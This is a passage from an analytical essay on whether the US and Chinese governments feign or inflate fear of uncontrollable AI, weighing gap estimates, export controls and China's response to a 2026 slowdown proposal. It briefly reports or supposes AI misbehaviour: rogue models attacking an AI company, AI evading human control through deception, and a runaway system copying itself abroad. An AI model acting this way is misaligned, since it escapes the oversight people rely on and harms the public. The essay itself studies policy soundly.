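# Why a government might feign or inflate fear of uncontrollable AI, and how to tell

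## What does it mean for a government to feign or inflate fear of uncontrollable AI?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Scientists and company founders have warned of it for years, and governments now do too. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of advanced AI, at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping, China's president, mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026. A senior official at China's internet regulator has since warned of "extreme loss of control".

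When a government warns that AI could become uncontrollable, its rivals often suspect a motive other than belief. A country that is behind in AI would gain if fear persuaded the leading country to slow down. A country that is ahead could use the same fear to defend its export controls, which in AI are mainly legal limits on selling chips abroad.

The suspicion that a government is feigning fear matters because an agreement to limit dangerous AI work depends on each side fearing the danger enough to keep its word, and a side that is only pretending has little reason to do so. Deterrence has the same weakness when it relies on shared fear, as in threats by states to sabotage each other's most reckless AI projects.

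### Three dangers in one warning

Officials and commentators often conflate loss of control with two other dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes the three by who or what causes the harm. Terrorists may use an AI system to make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure. A rival state may use one to gain economic or military dominance. Or humans may lose control of a system without anyone intending it.

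The remedies also differ. A government tries to prevent misuse by keeping capable systems out of the wrong hands, and it can race a rival or bargain with it. These remedies do little if the system escapes from its rightful owner, so a government that takes loss of control seriously has to worry about its own laboratories as well as everyone else's. Chan describes one such fear, that recursive self-improvement (AI companies' term for using AI systems to build better AI systems) could speed up until humans no longer control the process. Smaller events have already made the danger less abstract. In July 2026, rogue OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, and Chinese state media covered the attack widely.

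Public statements easily mix different fears about AI. Before the May 2026 summit between Xi and Donald Trump, the news agency AFP asked analysts about the two leaders' common worries for a report carried by The Standard. The report mentioned bioweapons, hacking and an "out of control" scenario within a few paragraphs. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong used that last phrase when talking about an AI arms race, so a reader cannot tell whether the machines or the governments would be out of control.

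A government may also have a less innocent reason to blur the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI with the fear that the rival will succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried race endangers every other state, while a state that succeeds in controlling a very capable AI threatens the survival of its peers. Other states therefore have grounds to object to the project whether it fails or succeeds. Loss of control is the more presentable objection, so a government may raise it even when it is more worried that the rival will win.

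### Belief, statement and gain

A government's beliefs, its statements and what it gains from those statements are separate facts, and some are much easier for outsiders to learn than others. The statements are public, and an observer can usually estimate the gain roughly from the country's position. The beliefs are harder to learn because officials discuss them in briefings and closed meetings. Ministries may also disagree, so it is most useful to define a government's belief as the working judgement of the people who decide policy.

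Professed concern is what a government says about the danger, whatever it believes. It can depart from belief in more than one way.

A government feigns concern when it claims a concern it doesn't have. Suppose a country's leaders consult their scientists and conclude that AI will remain an ordinary tool. Their foreign minister nevertheless tells the United Nations that runaway machines threaten humanity and asks for a worldwide halt to training more powerful models. The leaders want the halt because it would give their own companies two years to catch up.

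A government inflates fear when it has a real worry but describes the danger as larger, nearer or more certain than it believes. For example, a security ministry's analysts might put the chance of a serious loss of control at one in fifty over the next twenty years. A week before the vote on the ministry's budget, the minister might then tell parliament that it will probably happen within five years.

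A government has mixed motives when its worry is sincere but also serves its interests. For example, the cabinet of the country leading in AI might read an alarming forecast, believe it, and propose a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Everyone in the cabinet would know that the cap would also freeze the country's lead, but the cabinet would not have said anything it didn't believe.

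It is hard to prove that a government has inflated the danger of uncontrollable AI, because people disagree about how large that danger is. A critic who calls a warning inflated may simply rate the danger lower than the speaker does. Scholars use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, which a minister can do through an honest mistake. To show that a warning is insincere, the critic would have to compare it with the government's private estimate of the danger.

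### Why a motive does not show insincerity

The fact that a government benefits from warning about uncontrollable AI doesn't show that it is feigning fear, because fear and ambition often lead to the same policy.

For example, a government that cared only about staying ahead would use export controls to keep advanced chips from its rival. A government that truly feared loss of control might do the same, reasoning that a long lead would give it time to slow down and test its systems without losing the race. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* discusses an essay in which Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, makes this argument. Amodei wants democracies to keep as wide a lead over autocracies as they can, because it would give them "breathing room" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development.

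Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Someone who simply wanted to win would give the same answer, so a foreign observer learns very little from a preference for export controls about who is afraid.

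If frightened and unfrightened governments would adopt a policy equally often, seeing a government adopt it shouldn't change an observer's estimate of whether its fear is sincere. Conduct is evidence of sincere fear only if frightened governments would choose it more often than unfrightened ones.

Motive still matters. When a government visibly gains from a warning, it may be giving the warning for reasons other than belief, and that possibility is worth testing. A warning with no visible gain would be hard to explain except by belief, but such warnings are rare. Almost any state that fears a danger has an interest in policies against it, and those policies will usually burden others more than the state itself.

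### Cheap talk

A bare warning is weaker evidence of sincere fear than a policy is, because a government can issue a warning without giving anything up. Game theorists call this kind of statement cheap talk, and sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. A job applicant who says he is hard-working tells the interviewer almost nothing, because a lazy applicant would say the same.

Zeng told AFP that Xi and Trump could "commit to some rhetorical signal" on AI as a basis for further cooperation. Either leader could do so without fearing uncontrollable AI. In the same report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that China has little willingness "to make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety". Such commitments would bind a government to do things it might otherwise avoid, so they would be better evidence of real fear than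 rhetoric is.

Cheap talk may still be true, and it is sometimes useful. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can wave each other left or right and trust the wave, because neither wants a collision. Words carry information when the speaker has nothing to gain by misleading the listener, but this is seldom the case between rivals in AI. To be believed, they need a costly signal, which is an act that an insincere government would lose too much by imitating. Signalling theory explains when such an act should persuade.

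### One Chinese word for safety and security

Some apparent insincerity comes from translation. In English, "safety" means protection from any kind of harm, including harm from a faulty aircraft, while "security" usually implies an attacker. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

Translators from Chinese differ on whether to write "safety" or "security". The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, uses "safety" in its title but lists "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" in the heading of a passage that starts from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where most English readers would expect "safety". ChinAI's translation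 of the *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* keeps both words.

An official who sounds alarmed about AI may fear its misuse rather than a loss of control over it. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on the threats that AI poses to the country. Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) lists the threats he described as cyberattacks, data leaks, challenges to governance, and risks to political and ideological security. Chen wrote of "hostile forces" and of deepfakes that spread "political rumours", and he named American models as tools for finding and exploiting software flaws. He was describing people with a powerful tool, and he may have been sincere, but a foreign reader who learns only that China's security chief fears AI may think he means machines escaping human control.

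His emphasis fits how China's institutions are set up. The regulator that leads on AI controls sits under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, and the Party's political goals remain central to how the state thinks about AI, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Chan says officials do not want chatbots that say the wrong things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, make users psychologically dependent or help a mass movement to form. If a foreign government mistakes these worries for fear of runaway AI, and then sees Beijing spend its effort on content rules, it will wrongly conclude that Beijing was feigning that fear.

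*Ānquán* can also include loss of control. The second version of the governance framework covers open-source models, employment and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). English terms change too, as when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The danger a text names is a better guide to its subject than the word in its title.

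### How far China trails the United States

What a government can gain from feigning or inflating this fear depends on its position in AI development. The United States leads in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and China follows. Analysts usually measure the gap as the number of months between the release of a strong Chinese model and the earlier release of an American model that was equally capable.

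Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a later Epoch comparison that puts GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article adds that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models.

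The US government makes its own estimates of AI capability. CAISI (2026), the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. Its method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives a 50% chance when ability equals difficulty. CAISI uses the combined results to estimate one ability score for each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

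CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In cyber skills alone, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, a gap of only four months.

The estimated gap depends a good deal on the choice of tests. CAISI found that V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked for itself. DeepSeek concedes a gap of three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI committed to its own tests beforehand and included unpublished ones, which is a good reason to prefer the figure from those tests. But CAISI is hardly disinterested, since its parent agency, NIST, counts it as a key element in efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI".

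The gap between public releases may also understate the American lead. American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods.

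Claims that the gap has vanished mostly rest on other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% performance gap from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. A gap of a few points on a test can take months to close. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, after it beat the best American models in front-end coding tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Epoch AI also reports a four-month gap for 2026, but between open-weight models, whose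 files anyone can download, and closed ones, regardless of where their makers are based.

Most of the estimates given in months put the American lead at about four to nine, and politicians use the same range. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put it at "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. On a simple count, a pause of less than a year by the United States alone would use up the lead. A ChinaTalk article questions this, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from during a pause.

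## Why might a state that is behind in AI profess alarm?

A state that is only months behind in AI has an obvious reason to want the leading state to stop. It can't order its rival to stop, but it can try to frighten it into stopping. Critics suspect that a lagging state would warn of catastrophe from advanced AI in the hope that the leading state, persuaded or pressed by its own alarmed public, would accept limits on its most powerful models. Those limits would bind the leading state more, and the gap would close.

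A limit on AI may hold back the leading state more than its rival because the leader obeys it and the rival does not. This can also happen when both obey, if the leader has more to give up. For example, a ban on training anything better than today's best model stops the leader at once but lets every state behind it keep advancing until it reaches that level.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the lagging state is seven months behind (Epoch AI's average for Chinese models), both states normally improve at the same steady pace, and the limit lasts a year.

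| Limit | If both states obey | If only the leading state obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops better models | The gap is still seven months at the end | The lagging state draws level after seven months and ends five months ahead |
| Nobody exceeds the leading state's present level | The lagging state draws level after seven months | The lagging state draws level after seven months and ends five months ahead |
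| Everybody works at half speed | The gap is still seven months of normal progress | The gap shrinks to one month |

A freeze that everyone obeys doesn't help the lagging state catch up, but a ceiling lets it do so without cheating. A government that professed alarm in order to catch up would therefore strongly prefer a ceiling to a freeze, unless it planned to cheat, in which case any of these limits would work. The calculations slightly overstate the benefit of this strategy because they leave out how much Chinese companies learn from new American models.

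The leading state, like most governments, would also probably not accept limits just because its rival warned of danger. A foreign warning would have to work indirectly, by supporting people in the leading country who already wanted limits. In the United States, those people have been far more alarming than Beijing, so Americans hardly needed China to make them fear uncontrollable AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Chan finds nothing like this from China's political leaders or the founders of its AI companies.

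The idea is familiar from the study of weapons treaties. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), argued that governments pursue arms control for advantage over an adversary as well as for disarmament and stability. A government seeking advantage would try to limit the weapons in which its rival is strong and leave its own strengths unrestricted. Some contemporaries suspected Russia of this when the tsar called the Hague peace conference of 1899. A government with mixed motives may genuinely fear the weapons and still prefer the treaty that restricts its rival more.

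### The suspicion that China would cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest case against China. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They oppose all AI arms control. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle section, on the current state of AI, so the opening and closing sections are a better guide to their own views.

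Dodge and Hochberg believe that China strongly favors international arms control on AI, for two reasons. The first is that Beijing intends to cheat. American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, so Chinese leaders can count on American companies to obey more or less whatever the United States signs. They also know that the Communist Party will make sure Chinese companies don't obey. The second reason is that China is behind, above all in foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build their products) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

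They also argue that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while an adversary willing to break the rules went on learning. The same could happen in AI if one side's researchers stopped running large experiments and the other side's carried on in secret. The side that cheated would gain better models and a better understanding of what such models can do.

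The weak part of the argument is the evidence for China's intentions. Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document or official showing that Beijing plans to break an AI agreement. They argue from precedent, citing Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet and Russian violations of arms control treaties, and what they call a consistent Chinese habit of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. These precedents are a fair reason to demand strong verification, meaning checks that let each party see whether the other complies. They are much weaker evidence about whether China's leaders are pretending to be afraid, which Dodge and Hochberg do not really address.

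If Dodge and Hochberg are right that China has a settled plan to cheat, its professed concern is probably feigned or inflated. A government that secretly continued forbidden work would run, in its own laboratories, the risk it had warned about. Some governments might accept that risk for fear of losing the race, but such a plan would fit much better with leaders who thought the danger small.

The scheme is also hard to carry out once the leading state suspects it. Dodge and Hochberg say that effective verification is impossible because the companies keep the workings of their models secret. An American government that agreed with them would refuse to sign, and the lagging state would have gained nothing by warning of catastrophe. The scheme works only if the leading state is frightened enough to accept limits but trusts its rival enough not to insist on checks. If the lagging state wanted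 an agreement, it would have to offer inspections, which would stop it from cheating.

### Chips and technology

A lagging state can benefit from a reputation for caution even if nobody slows down. Supporters of American export controls argue partly that powerful AI would be dangerous in Chinese hands. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". This argument for withholding chips is harder to make if China appears careful and responsible.

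Alarm is an awkward tool for persuading a rival to sell chips. The more dangerous a government makes advanced AI sound, the more reason its rival has to withhold the means to build it. A state that wanted chips would do better to sound calm and competent, like a buyer that takes the risks seriously, has rules and can be trusted. China's foreign ministry does speak in roughly this way, promising AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". But a government could make that promise whatever its motives, so it can't show that chips are the reason.

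When Chinese officials attack the US chip controls directly, they tend to argue that the controls are unfair. That argument doesn't depend on China fearing AI, or on anyone believing that it does. In January 2025 the United States announced new export rules for AI chips. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called them an "obstacle strategy" meant to deprive China and many developing countries of their right to technological progress, and said that AI should not become a "game for wealthy countries and individuals" (Mo, 2025, *China voices opposition to US new export rules*, China Daily).

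A more careful version of the argument does rely on a shared concern for safety. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made it in comments to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao for its article *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*. He accepted that controls on chips and on the copying of models can have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property. But he said that if measures are judged by whether they delay China's progress, safety policy easily turns into competition policy. A Chinese negotiator can make this argument only if he first grants that the safety problem is real, which gives the government some reason to profess concern whatever it believes.

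A state that is behind might also profess alarm to gain access to technology. Dodge and Hochberg note that China's 2025 global action plan called for international cooperation on developing AI as well as on regulating it. Even cooperation on safety could help such a state commercially, because methods for controlling a model also make it follow instructions more reliably, and customers will pay for that. Joint testing would show Chinese engineers what the best American models can do, and perhaps something about how their makers built them.

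A government could in principle feign alarm to get foreign technology through safety talks, but it would take a good deal of feigning for a fairly small gain over what its companies may already be getting. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models on an "industrial scale", according to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation had no basis in fact or law and that companies everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies have found a quicker way to get American technology than years of safety talks.

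### The American offer to slow down

In September 2026 outsiders could see how a lagging state responds when influential people in the leading state propose to slow down. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed. If Chinese leaders had been professing alarm to slow the Americans, the essay proposed what they wanted, and they could have praised it without giving anything up.

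The foreign ministry responded two days later. Guo told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He said all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". News outlets around the world presented this in headlines as a rejection of the slowdown. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, a Bosnian edition of a Forbes report, has such a headline but notes that Guo did not directly comment on the proposal to slow down.

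The answer looks rather different in the ministry's Chinese text. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reproduces that text with the question, in which the Reuters reporter mentioned the calls for a slowdown and then Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would put American national security at risk. Where the English has "fear-mongering", Guo's Chinese words mean spreading various "threat narratives". That phrase fits a complaint about people who call China a threat at least as well as a complaint about people who fear AI. Xinhua's English report omits the part of the question about China, so a foreign reader would naturally suppose that Guo was dismissing the fear of AI itself.

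After the briefing on 15 September, Bloomberg asked the ministry to explain, and to say how China judged risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. In his second answer, Guo professed some concern. He said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments should strengthen safeguards to prevent it from "getting out of control", as quoted in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He again said nothing in favour of slowing down.

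State media were much ruder. On 13 September Global Times, a state tabloid, called Amodei's proposals a Cold War script for the AI industry. According to Forbes BiH, the paper summarised them as a plan to choke China's development first to widen the gap, then open conditional talks with Beijing about a slowdown. Two days later, according to Lianhe Zaobao, Global Times wrote that Amodei was acting out of commercial self-interest, to protect a monopoly. Other Chinese outlets called the warnings "fear marketing" by American companies that wanted to keep their lead, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which draws on a New York Times report. The Chinese press thus accused American companies of roughly the same tactic that Dodge and Hochberg attribute to Beijing.

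China's response to the offer seems to count against the theory that it professes alarm in order to slow the United States. A government with that aim should have welcomed the offer, or at least not scolded the people who made it. But such a government might still have turned this particular offer down, for several reasons.

### An offer with conditions

Amodei's plan let the democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. He also wanted Washington to ban the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and act against distillation and the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Lianhe Zaobao reports his estimate that these measures, if carried out well, would considerably widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He wanted safety talks with China, but from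 a position of strength.

This was a bad deal for a Chinese government that cared only about catching up. American companies would slow down for a while, but China would lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models for much longer, and could easily end up further behind than it started. Someone with only that goal who read the essay carefully would have objected to it, as Guo did.

This makes the evidence considerably weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government feigning alarm to slow its rival would reject an unconditional offer four times in ten, and any other government would reject it seven times in ten. A rejection would then multiply the odds that the government is feigning for this reason by 4/7, cutting them nearly in half. If the conditions attached to the offer raise the chances of rejection to eight in ten and nine in ten respectively, a rejection multiplies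 the odds by 8/9, which barely changes them.

China's response is still some evidence of its motives, because it could have supported a slowdown while rejecting the rest of the package. OhmyNews notes that Altman and Musk publicly supported slowing down, but does not say that they supported the measures against China. Guo could likewise have welcomed the slower pace and condemned the chip bans. Only days earlier, the commerce ministry had given a similarly mixed reply on distillation, threatening countermeasures but also saying that it was ready for constructive talks on AI between the two governments, on equal terms. When Bloomberg's question gave the foreign ministry a second chance, Guo asked for safeguards and multilateral rules but did not address the pace of development. If China's main aim had been to slow the Americans, he would probably have said something in favor of slowing down.

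Beijing might have kept quiet for tactical reasons. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying it could cost the United States its lead. According to Sina, he also claimed there was a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that only China was pleased about it. Praise from Beijing would have seemed to prove him right and embarrassed the Americans who wanted to go slower. This would explain silence fairly well, but it doesn't explain as well why Chinese state media spent several days attacking Amodei, unless the attacks were meant to make his plan more attractive in Washington. Anyone who assumes that can fit any Chinese response into the theory, so the response is no longer evidence for or against it.

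### Rules without a slowdown

China may want international rules for AI but no limit on how fast it develops. The record of that week supports this reading well. At the briefing where Guo spoke of fear-mongering, he also described Xi's trip to a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) records that Xi had proposed an "open source and inclusive AI initiative", with China leading the creation of an open-source AI community for the group. A government that wanted the whole world to slow down would be unlikely to promise that same weekend to spread AI more widely.

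Chinese commentators object especially to rules that would fix the present ranking. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". A freeze that both sides obeyed would do that, as the arithmetic above shows. OhmyNews concludes that China objects only to an American company writing the speed limit, not to the limit itself. Neither of Guo's answers supports that. He said who should make the rules, but he didn't say that China would accept a speed limit from anybody, including the United Nations.

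If this reading is right, China's professed concern is sincere or brings it some benefit other than delay. A say in writing international rules, for example, is worth having even if the rules never slow anyone down.

### A country that expects to catch up

A state that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to want a freeze. Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, described this attitude in February 2026, as reported in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026). In his account, Americans tend to see a winner-take-all race, while Beijing assumes that even if the United States gets there first, Chinese industry will quickly close the gap, as it did with electric cars, smartphones and the internet. According to the same article, Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology,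 told a conference in January that the internet began in the United States but China soon led in consumer applications. He expected AI to follow the same pattern.

Usage figures give some support to this confidence. OhmyNews cites data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. In the week ending 6 September, Chinese models handled 56.72 trillion of its 115 trillion tokens (the pieces of words in which such services measure use). It was the nineteenth week in a row that they had handled more than American models. These figures show why a Chinese official might think that things are going well enough without a pause. They don't show that China is ahead in general, because OpenRouter is one service among many and attracts developers who shop around for low prices.

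This explanation is hard to reconcile with that of Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to want a slowdown because it is behind. Being behind gives a country a reason to want a slowdown only if it doubts that it can catch up otherwise, or if it plans to cheat. A government that was confident of catching up and meant to keep its promises would refuse an equal freeze, whether or not its worries about AI were sincere.

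### A danger that seems far away

Chan himself thinks China lacks interest because its policymakers believe the danger is distant. Leaders of American AI companies believe that the takeoff, when recursive self-improvement might outrun human control, could be close. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they expect the takeoff to be far off. Chan says Chinese policymakers seem to share that view. They give more attention to securing their supply chains for AI and getting businesses to use it. He asks why China would agree to slow down if it doesn't think a crisis is imminent.

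NDTV adds a reason that is more political than technical: many people in China trust the Communist Party to deal with a rogue AI as it has dealt with other threats to order. During the pandemic, the authorities locked down cities and tracked millions of residents. Against a runaway system, they could cut the power, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. Engineers may doubt that these measures would stop a capable system that had already copied itself abroad, but officials who expect them to work would have less to fear.

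Chan is inferring what policymakers think from what they say and do, so he rightly hedges with "seem". His explanation is still the simplest one available, because it accounts for both of Guo's answers without a hidden plan. Officials who regard loss of control as a real but remote problem would express only mild concern. They would ask for safeguards, publish a framework, send the question to the United Nations, and see no reason to stop.

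If Chinese leaders came to believe that the takeoff was near while China was still behind, they would have both a sincere reason to accept a slowdown and a strategic reason to propose one. Foreign governments would then find it much harder to tell the two motives apart than they did in September 2026.

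## Why might a state that is ahead in AI profess alarm?

A country that is ahead in AI can also gain from fear, because fear gives it a respectable reason to keep other countries behind. Suppose an American official announced that China must not buy the best chips because the United States wants to stay richer and stronger. Most governments would resent that. If the official said instead that advanced AI could help someone kill many people, and that responsible countries must keep it out of the wrong hands, the same restriction would look like a duty.

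Citing safety as the reason for export controls also helps to recruit allies. The controls work badly when other suppliers fill the gap, and some of the most important machines for making chips come from the Netherlands and Japan. Companies there lose sales when they stop supplying China, so their governments want a better reason than American advantage, such as a danger that threatens their countries too. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Washington dragged both countries into its contest with China against their will, and that they kept resisting parts of the controls.

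A leading state might also profess alarm to preserve its lead. If it cared only about that lead, it would propose a freeze, which maintains the gap if everyone obeys it, or, even better for itself, rules that allow it alone to continue. Soviet diplomats suspected that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would do the latter.

Warning about loss of control is awkward for a leading state, because anyone who believed the warning would want to inspect the laboratory with the most capable model first, and that laboratory is in the leading state. Warning about misuse doesn't have this drawback, because a government can say that a chip is dangerous in hostile hands but harmless in its own. A government that only wanted to hold others back would therefore talk about terrorists, hackers and hostile armies, and say as little as possible about losing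 control of AI.

### The Chinese charge of containment

Global Times, the state tabloid that attacked Amodei's essay, published a broader charge on 16 September 2026. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who say that the Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to stop are both trying to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. The experts say both groups are anxious because China is catching up.

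Ma Jihua, who studies the telecommunications industry, thinks American companies call for a slowdown to pressure China and stop it from closing the gap. He doubts that any of them will slow down themselves: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade puts more weight on money. He regards talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't yet bought them an overwhelming lead. Li's explanation could be true even if those companies never thought about China.

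The charge groups together people who disagreed with each other. Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run companies, favored slowing down. The politicians Qi quotes opposed it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that laboratories should answer for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead. Trump had rejected a slowdown too. The politicians hardly professed fear of uncontrollable AI, so if anyone in this dispute was feigning that fear to hold China back, it was the companies.

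Much of the charge is true, and the Americans it concerns would probably admit it. Johnson and Bessent say in public that they want to stay ahead of China. Amodei does too, and he asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay in which he asked for a slower pace. The Chinese experts have shown that these Americans share an interest in the American lead, but they haven't shown that anyone's fear is false.

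Their theory is also hard to test as Global Times presents it. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both ways of containing China, then nothing an American says about the pace of AI could count against the theory. To make it testable, its supporters would have to name something the United States would do if it were really afraid but not otherwise.

### The reasons in the chip rules

Export rules are a better source for a government's stated reasons than interviews, because the officials who write the rules usually have to explain why the restriction is necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued three major sets of AI chip rules under President Biden, in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025.

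The 2022 rules required a licence to send advanced chips, and some of the equipment for making them, to China. The Bureau's reasons were military. Kot's 2025 Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, quotes its claim that the Chinese army had used supercomputers to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles. The Bureau also expected foreign armed forces to use AI for logistics, radar, jamming and faster decisions, and their intelligence services to use it to track citizens.

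In October 2023 the Bureau changed the technical limits on chips and extended the controls to more countries. The controls also began to cover companies headquartered in a country of concern, such as China, wherever they were buying. The Bureau later said it made these changes to keep the controls targeted and effective, and it did not claim to have discovered a new kind of danger.

The January 2025 rule, known as the AI Diffusion rule, went much further. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders, and for the first time it covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the controls by citing an intelligence assessment that AI could serve armies and intelligence agencies, help non-experts build weapons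 of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance. It gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could provide instructions and troubleshooting to someone making a weapon.

Loss of control is missing from that rationale and from the overview of the new controls that follows it, though two passages come close. The Bureau quotes a memorandum in which Biden wrote that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections. It also says that spreading the technology in stages would leave time to develop safety measures before the most advanced models reached the rest of the world. Both passages are consistent with a fear of losing control, but the first applies equally to a hospital relying on a faulty model, and neither would make anyone afraid of runaway machines.

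Biden's officials did name the danger elsewhere. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by the serious risks they could pose, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The order required American companies to tell the government when they trained such models and to share the results of their safety tests.

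The Biden administration wrote about machines evading human control in an order that placed duties on American companies. When its officials justified withholding chips from China, they wrote about weapons, hacking and surveillance. This is nearly the reverse of what the theory of strategic alarm predicts. If they had invented the fear of uncontrollable AI to restrain a rival, they would have put it in the chip rules.

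### Advantage as a stated aim

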